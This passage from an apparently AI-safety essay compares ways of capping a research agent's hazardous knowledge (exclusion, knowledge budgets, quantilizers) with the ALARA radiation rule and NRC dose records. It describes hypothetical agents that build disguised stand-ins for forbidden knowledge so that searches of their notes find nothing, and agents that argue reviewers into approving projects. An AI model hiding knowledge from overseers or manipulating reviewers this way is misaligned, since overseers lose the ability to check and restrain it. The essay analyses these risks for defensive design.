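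A capable agent may also get around the exclusion without planning to. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that must predict everything in the world except the contents of a basement. To improve its other predictions, it might build something that is technically not a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. A research agent forbidden to represent how a virus enters a cell could similarly end up with an unnamed variable that predicts infection just as well, and anyone searching its notes for the forbidden topic would find nothing.

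Keeping the relevant papers away from the agent is simpler, but it tests something else, and an agent may still work out a subject it hasn't read about. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a forum post, remarks that an AI barred from the library would be a poor model for safety techniques meant to work generally.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that nobody had investigated how to build a reflectively stable exclusion. He also pointed out that most practical uses wouldn't need a perfect one. A knowledge budget doesn't need one, since it already allows 60 units. An exclusion that halved the speed at which the agent learned about pathogens would be worth having, as long as the operator kept the limit in place and didn't assume that the agent lacked the excluded knowledge.

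### As low as reasonably achievable

Radiation protection has long had a rule for doses below the limit. The most recent comprehensive recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, from 2007, are based on three principles. An activity that exposes people to radiation must do more good than harm, each person's total dose must stay within a limit, and doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable", taking economic and societal factors into account. Under the last principle, known as ALARA, a power plant that keeps every worker within the limit can still be at fault if it could easily have kept their doses lower.

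Workers' doses are far below the limits. The United States allows 5 rem a year, where a rem is a unit of dose adjusted for biological harm. Among workers with a measurable dose at sites licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the average in 2024 was 0.16 rem, about 3% of the limit. Thirty years at that rate would total 4.8 rem, less than the limit for a single year. The average is also 8% of the ICRP's stricter recommended limit, which is 2 rem a year averaged over five years. At the Energy Department's sites, according to ORISE's *2024 Summary*, nobody exceeded 5 rem, and the 19% of monitored people who had a measurable dose averaged 1% of that limit. Breaches do occur, and the NRC recorded one at an industrial radiography company in 2018.

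Not all of this is due to ALARA. Power companies already have reasons to keep doses low, because a reactor doesn't produce more electricity when its workers absorb more radiation, and working in a high-radiation area is slow and expensive. A research agent in the running example gets all its value from the knowledge that the limit restricts. Its incentives are close to the reverse of a power company's, so an ALARA rule would have to restrain it much more.

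The United States may soon provide a better test. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its regulations while keeping the main dose limits, and the Energy Department has already stopped using it. WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes an industry representative who denies that companies will "let everything run up to the limits". In WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, argues that companies would lose an incentive to maintain protective practices. If the change takes effect in 2027, later dose records should show whether doses rise toward the limits, at least in an industry where exposure brings no direct benefit.

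The NRC complains that "reasonably" has no clear meaning. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule to drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable. That could mean 50 or 25. According to the NRC, companies came to feel obliged to use any available means of reducing a dose, however small the benefit. They also differ widely in how much they will spend to reduce a dose, and generally spend well above the agency's benchmark.

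A knowledge budget would have the same problem. Suppose one reviewer considers a project reasonable if it yields at least 5 in research value per unit of knowledge, and another requires 9. The first would let the agent continue to about 58 units, for a value of 496. The second would stop it at 25, for a value of about 263. Writing the minimum into the rule removes the disagreement, but it also turns ALARA into a fixed minimum value per unit, combined with a limit on total units. If research then became ten times as valuable, either minimum would let the agent use the whole budget.

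### Who decides what is reasonable?

An earlier ICRP consultation draft leaves this judgement to each site's managers and the national authorities. For a research agent, the manager is a doubtful choice, because a manager who wants results will find most projects reasonable. So will the agent, if its reward is research value. Radiation workers can at least object to their own doses, but the people at risk from a novel pathogen have no part in the laboratory's decisions. The judge would have to be an outsider who gains nothing from the research and has the authority to refuse a project even when it fits the budget.

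Such a reviewer could start by asking whether the agent can get the same result with less hazardous knowledge. Suppose one way of testing a gene therapy has a charge of 6 and a value of 40, while another has a charge of 2 and a value of 38. The second is clearly the reasonable choice, and a maximiser near its limit would also choose it, because the 4 units it saves are worth about 19 at a shadow price of 4.8. But the maximiser would then spend those units on something else. Under ALARA they stay unspent unless another project justifies them, so the reviewer also has to judge whether each additional project should happen.

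The NRC's proposed replacement avoids some of these judgements. Its "graded approach" would require stricter protective measures as doses pass set levels below the limit. An operator could similarly require an outside review at 40 units and a fresh test of the agent's stock at 50. These checks are easier to enforce than a duty to be reasonable, and they would catch some errors in the ledger. But an agent could still reach 60 if the research was worth the extra review and testing.

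ALARA also assumes a different relation between exposure and harm. The NRC still uses a model in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no known safe level, so even a small reduction helps. Other injuries, such as some skin damage, appear only above a threshold dose, and a limit set safely below that dose can prevent them. A forbidden capability is like the skin damage, because an agent lacks it until its knowledge reaches a threshold. But when nobody knows where that threshold is, or who might later obtain the agent's knowledge, each unit left unspent lowers the risk a little, which is a reason to stay below the limit.

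### Research lost, and stronger agents

The table applies each proposal to the running example, keeping the limit of 60. The quantilizer samples from the top tenth of trusted plans that end between 0 and 40 units, and the ALARA reviewer requires 6 in research value per unit. The last column shows the final stock if every unit of knowledge becomes ten times as valuable and the rules stay the same.

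| Goal | Final stock | Research value | Final stock at tenfold value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise research value | 60 | 504 | 60 |
| Finish a task worth 384 at the lowest charge | 40 | 384 | 3.3 |
| Quantilizer | 38 on average | 369 on average | 38 on average |
| Complete exclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALARA, with a required value of 6 per unit | 50 | 450 | 60 |

In this example, exclusion loses all the research because there is no other source of value. An agent with safe routes to the same results would lose less.

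An agent can also become stronger in ways other than doing more valuable research. An agent that reasons better will find more routes to an excluded fact, so exclusion is likely to fail when the operator most needs it. An agent that argues better can make more of its projects look reasonable to an ALARA reviewer. The quantilizer's bound doesn't depend on the agent's ability, but the operator can always get more research by shrinking q, which reduces the protection each time. The finishable task remains the most effective as agents get stronger, because a stronger agent can use its ability to find a route with a lower charge. It will do so only if its goal is to minimize the charge. If its goal is to maximize the chance of success, it will find more ways to spend the remaining budget on making success more certain.

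All of this assumes that the agent learns the goal its designers intended. An agent trained on years of open-ended research and then told to finish one task using little of its budget might keep some of its habits from training. The operator therefore has to train the agent to use less, measure whether it does so when it has plenty of budget, and keep blocking any step that would exceed the limit.
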